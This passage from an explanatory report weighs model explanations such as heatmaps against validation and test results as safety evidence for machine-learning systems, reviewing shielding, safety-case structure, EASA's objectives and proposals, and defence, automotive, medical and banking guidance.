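*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) comes closer to testing the effect on a whole system. It uses labelled data to calculate confidence intervals for how often a system's perception makes each kind of mistake. A separate program, called a shield, then blocks any action that could be too dangerous given those intervals. In four case studies, this made the systems safer than the best existing methods did.

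The shield's guarantee holds for a limited number of steps, and only if the true perception error rates lie within the intervals. If a detector misses 24% of pedestrians at night when the upper limit of the night interval is 6%, the guarantee does not hold, and the shield could allow actions it should have blocked.

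## What do safety cases and regulators accept explanations as evidence for?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. An engineer uses it to show a regulator how her test results, her bound and her reasons for trusting the bound in operation fit together. If she also has an explanation of the model, she has to decide which claim it supports.

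### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres". Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test log. The argument is the reason the evidence would make the claim true, and it usually splits the claim into smaller ones that a test, a proof or a document can support.

For a pedestrian detector like SMIRK, the main claims and their evidence might look like this:

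| Claim | Main evidence | What an explanation can add |
|---|---|---|
| The miss rate is low enough on images like the test images | Misses counted on labelled images | Nothing, unless it comes with a proof or a measured disagreement rate |
| The test images represent the operating domain | Records of how the engineers chose them | Conditions that affect the detector and that the tests left out |
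| The system notices when it leaves the domain | Tests of the monitor on unsuitable images | Quantities worth monitoring |
| Engineers can find the cause of a failure | Recorded inputs and outputs | Possible causes to test |

A heatmap is especially weak evidence for the first claim. Engineers usually make heatmaps for the boxes a detector has drawn, and a missed pedestrian has no box. A thousand sensible heatmaps are therefore compatible with a miss rate of either 1% or 20%. Verified regions and compact proofs can support the claim directly, but the number then comes from the proof.

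An explanation contributes most to the second claim, that the tests represent the operating domain, mainly by giving reasons to doubt it. Suppose a heatmap and a follow-up test show that the detector relies on shadows, and all the test images are sunny. A reviewer now has a reason to reject the claim, which safety engineers call a defeater. The engineer can answer it by testing on overcast days or by excluding them from the domain, and either makes the safety case stronger.

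An explanation that reveals no problem supports the claim only weakly. In the earlier example, there was still a 10% chance of a shortcut after a clean report. If there is also a 5% chance that the test bound is too low, an argument that requires both the absence of a shortcut and a high enough bound has up to a 15% chance of failing.

After a failure, an explanation can suggest what to repair. But repairing a network usually means retraining it, and the existing test results are from before the retraining. So the engineer needs new evidence for the first claim, even if the explanation identified the cause correctly.

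Burton's framework for safety cases has four classes of evidence: measurements of the remaining error rate, evidence about particular weaknesses, evidence that design measures work, and evidence that safeguards in operation work. Explanations fit best as evidence about weaknesses. They can also help check a design measure, such as Borg and colleagues' decision to add images of cylinders to the training data. An explanation might show that the network no longer responds to every upright object, although counting its false detections on new images of cylinders would be a more direct test.

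Jia and colleagues built a safety argument around explanations of a model that predicts when a patient can come off a ventilator. In such an argument, a doctor can check whether the features that influence the model's predictions make clinical sense. This check is useful, but it can't establish how well the model performs, because McDermid and colleagues' two ventilator networks had almost the same accuracy even though they differed in the features they relied on.

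### When interpretability is itself the claim

In 2020, Ward and Habli published an argument template for interpretability that a team can fill in for its own system. The top claim is that the model is interpretable enough for its context. To support this claim, the team has to show that it chose the right method and format for the time, setting and audience.

With SMIRK, an engineer can study a heatmap for an hour before release, but a driver with less than four seconds before a collision cannot use one. After a crash, an investigator would need the recorded images and a way to rerun the exact version of the network that was in the car.

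Ward and Habli intended their interpretability argument pattern as one part of a wider safety case. It can't replace the other parts, because a short decision tree could satisfy the whole pattern and still fail to detect half of all pedestrians.

The same limit applies to Assurance Platform's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study of software that learned to manage aircraft in a simulation of London's airspace. The simulation draws on data from more than 20 million flights. The stated assurance goal is explainability, so even a complete argument for that goal would not show how often the software lets two aircraft come too close.

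### EASA's objectives

The aviation agency EASA gives the most detailed official treatment of explanations in Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning (March 2024). EASA distinguishes explainability from learning assurance, which covers the steps that give confidence in a trained model's performance, from choosing the data to testing the finished software. It makes learning assurance a prerequisite for explainability, which it calls "impractical" without that confidence.

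This order makes sense for the pedestrian detector, because an account of how it finds pedestrians is of little use until someone has established that it finds them. But EASA also expects explanations to support learning assurance, because the development process may not make the inner design of a complex network clear enough.

These two positions could lead to a circular argument. An engineer might argue that her tests are adequate because the explanation looks sensible, and that the explanation is trustworthy because the tests went well. She can avoid this by measuring performance first, using the explanation to look for conditions that the tests missed, and then testing those conditions.

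Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) report in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* on a joint project between EASA and Daedalean, a maker of flight software. One aim was to identify gaps in learning assurance that explanations could fill, "if any". They also stress that performance guarantees must still hold when the network is moved from the development computer to the aircraft. Engineers often simplify a network to make it run faster on board, so an explanation of the original may not describe the simplified version.

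Under objectives EXP-01 and EXP-02, an applicant identifies the people other than end users who need explanations, such as engineers and accident investigators, and describes what each group needs. EASA lists three goals that the explanations should at least support:

- **A stronger link between input and output.** With ordinary software, an engineer can trace an output to a written requirement. A network has no such trail, so she needs another way to connect what it receives with what it does.
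- **Detection of residual bias.** Explanations have a real record here, as with the source tags on horse photographs, but they detect some kinds of bias much better than others.
- **Absence of unintended behaviours.** An explanation can reveal an unintended behaviour. It can't show that there are no others, unless it comes with a proof that covers all the inputs concerned.

Under Objective EXP-03, the applicant should choose and document suitable methods. EASA's examples of methods for explaining a whole model include finding the inputs that most strongly activate parts of the network. Its examples for a single output include saliency maps and local approximations, the family that includes LIME. EASA calls this material "illustrative" because it applies mainly to image networks and research is still changing. The objective sets no minimum for a method's fidelity or for the share of faults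 it must detect, so an applicant could document a method without showing that it works.

The limits on performance come from other objectives, none of which requires a heatmap. Objective EXP-04 requires the system to indicate its confidence in its output. EXP-05, EXP-06 and EXP-07 require it to monitor whether its inputs, outputs and confidence stay within specified limits. EXP-05 covers the distribution of the inputs as well as their range. For example, a check on the distribution would detect a rise in night images from 10% to 40% of the total, even if each image is within the allowed range.

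EASA also expects evidence that the tests cover the whole operating domain. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests dividing the domain into small boxes and checking how much data each box contains and how stable the model is there. The number of boxes multiplies with every condition added.

Sensitivity analysis can justify leaving a condition out, but an explanation can also show that one is missing. If an explanation reveals that the detector relies on street lights, the engineer has to add street lighting as a condition, and using five levels of it multiplies the number of boxes by five.

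Two further objectives are to record enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident. Investigators can then use explanations to diagnose the failure, provided they also have the network that produced those outputs.

### EASA's proposals since 2024

Issue 2 is guidance that anticipates future rules. EASA published a first proposal for those rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them.

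EASA's comments in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* suggest that it treats explanations separately from performance evidence. Organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators and detect deviations from them. Explanations would help operators understand a system's limitations and intervene safely. EASA would also forbid safety-related systems to keep learning in service. The model would then stay the same between approved updates, which would make a performance bound from testing easier to maintain.

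120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a website about drone rules, reports that EASA's proposal covers explanations for operators under human-centred design, in a separate specification from risk assessment, and excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic. The proposal's strictest likelihood category is less than one event in a billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying without a break would need more than 340 years to accumulate those hours, and no explanation method today can make up for the missing hours for a large network.

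EASA (2026) drew this distinction more clearly in a September paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. It places evidence that a system performs its function safely and reliably under AI assurance, and explanations under the information people need to understand the system's function, limitations and outputs. The paper also suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants. Explanations appear in the question about the human role, alongside alerts, training and the ability to override the system, but not in the question about verifying performance.

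EASA (2026) also released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper in June and accepted comments until 12 August. The proposed issue adds guidance on reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which a person may be absent during operation. An essay on its opening chapters, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes two kinds of explanation. Operational explanations give users what they need at the moment of use, and development explanations give engineers, certifiers and investigators more technical detail.

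According to mefby, the goal of the new issue is "bounded and managed uncertainty", since nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system. The main way to achieve this is to declare the conditions that the system can handle and put safeguards around them, which is closer to setting an operating limit than to understanding the network.

None of this was a final rule by 10 September 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that comments on NPA 2025-07 had closed in March and that EASA's responses were still pending. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation. According to EASA's terms of reference, the work is meant to amend rules on aircrew, air traffic control and aerodromes, among others.

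Regulators can also attach a special condition to a particular kind of product before general rules exist. The CAA, the UK's aviation regulator, opened a consultation on a special condition for machine learning. The condition notes that the existing specifications for small aeroplanes don't adequately cover explainability.

### Defence, cars, medicine and banking

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), similarly treats understanding and reliability as separate ethical principles. It requires teams to demonstrate, with a confidence that matches the risk, that systems meet their performance targets, and it calls for interpretability that suits the context.

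Matching confidence to risk affects how much testing a team needs. For example, showing that a bomb-disposal robot fails less than 1% of the time takes 299 failure-free tests at 95% confidence and 688 at 99.9%. A better explanation of the robot wouldn't reduce the number of tests needed.

In the directive, "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks recommended practice. But the MOD describes it as an aiming point, because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply.

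For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends the existing safety standards to learned components and calls for an assurance argument from developers. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) describes explanation methods that can meet the needs of different audiences. A carmaker could use ISO/IEC TS 6254 to choose an explanation for its engineers, but it would still need test results for the assurance argument under ISO/PAS 8800.

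The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on medical devices that contain AI in January 2025. It recommended that manufacturers report performance with confidence intervals and give separate results for relevant groups of patients. Separating results by group resembles dividing an operating domain, and an explanation of the model could suggest a group that the manufacturer had overlooked.

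US banking regulators gave explanations a larger role in their 2011 guidance on model risk. They asked banks to check whether a model's design was sound, monitor the model in use, and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. They also recommended sensitivity analysis, including changing several inputs at once to find unexpected interactions like the one between X2 and X3. The comparison with outcomes was a separate step, so banks were still expected to measure a model's errors even if its design was plausible.

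These documents differ in force:

| Document | Is it binding? |
|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Not in general, though EASA may refer to it in an individual certification project |
| NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03 | No, both are proposals |
| JSP 936 | Its "must" requirements are compulsory for UK defence projects that include AI |
| ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/IEC TS 6254 | No, unless a contract or a regulation calls for them |
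| FDA guidance | No, although the law behind it requires evidence that devices are safe and effective |
| US bank model-risk guidance | No, supervisory guidance doesn't have the force of law |

US credit law requires a lender that refuses someone credit to give the specific reasons or tell the applicant of their right to ask for them. This requirement protects the applicant, but meeting it is little evidence of how well the lender's model performs, since a lender could give an accurate reason for every refusal while using a model that predicts defaults badly.

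### Explanation or validation?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that hospitals should not require explanations from medical AI. They called it a false hope that current methods would give doctors good reasons to trust an individual prediction. They instead recommended rigorous validation on both the developer's own data and data from elsewhere.

They object that a heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the model's prediction, but not which feature in that part the model responded to. If the heatmap highlights part of a lung, a doctor may assume that the model responded to the same cloudy patch she noticed. It could equally have responded to the outline of the heart or to some texture that no doctor would use. Because the doctor is guessing at the feature, a wrong prediction may look well founded to her.

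They also point out that doctors have long prescribed paracetamol, which trials showed to be effective, although researchers only partly understand how it works. On this view, a model that performs well in equally careful trials doesn't also need an explanation of how it works, and requiring one might keep a more accurate model from patients.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes nearly the opposite position. It told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use in aviation if people can't understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. *Explainable AI* (2026) makes a more moderate case for explanations as a route to certification. It compares them to a structural inspection, which shows both why a structure holds up and how it has performed so far, and proposes checking the explanations against physical laws.

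Nobody has a formula for converting a heatmap into a miss rate, whereas an inspector who measures a crack in a bridge can use established mechanics to calculate how much load the bridge will bear. Where a physical law does apply, an engineer can often check the model's outputs against it directly, without an explanation.

Safety engineers such as Jia and colleagues want both kinds of evidence, and the chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs show why. Suppose an opaque model misses 5% of collapsed lungs in validation, where nearly all the patients already have a tube, and a readable model misses 8%. The readable model seems worse, with 30 more misses per 1,000 patients with the condition. But if one patient in ten has no tube yet when the models are in use, and the opaque model misses half of those, its miss rate is 0.9 · 5% + 0.1 · 50% = 9.5%. The readable model is then the better choice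 if it still misses 8%.

A heatmap that highlighted the tube could have prompted the hospital to collect X-rays of untreated patients. Ghassemi and colleagues could fairly reply that a good validation plan would have included those patients anyway, and that only testing the model on them reveals the 50% figure. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how often validators think of the important groups without help from explanations. Tests were the first to expose the faulty X-ray classifiers, but heatmaps were the first to reveal the problem with the source tags on the horse photographs.

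The two sides also have partly different users in mind. Ghassemi and colleagues object mainly to explaining single predictions to doctors at the bedside, and they accept that the same methods can help describe a model's general behaviour. Jia and colleagues write about developers who have time to test what an explanation suggests. A regulator could accept both arguments by asking developers to investigate their models with explanations but basing approval only on validation results.
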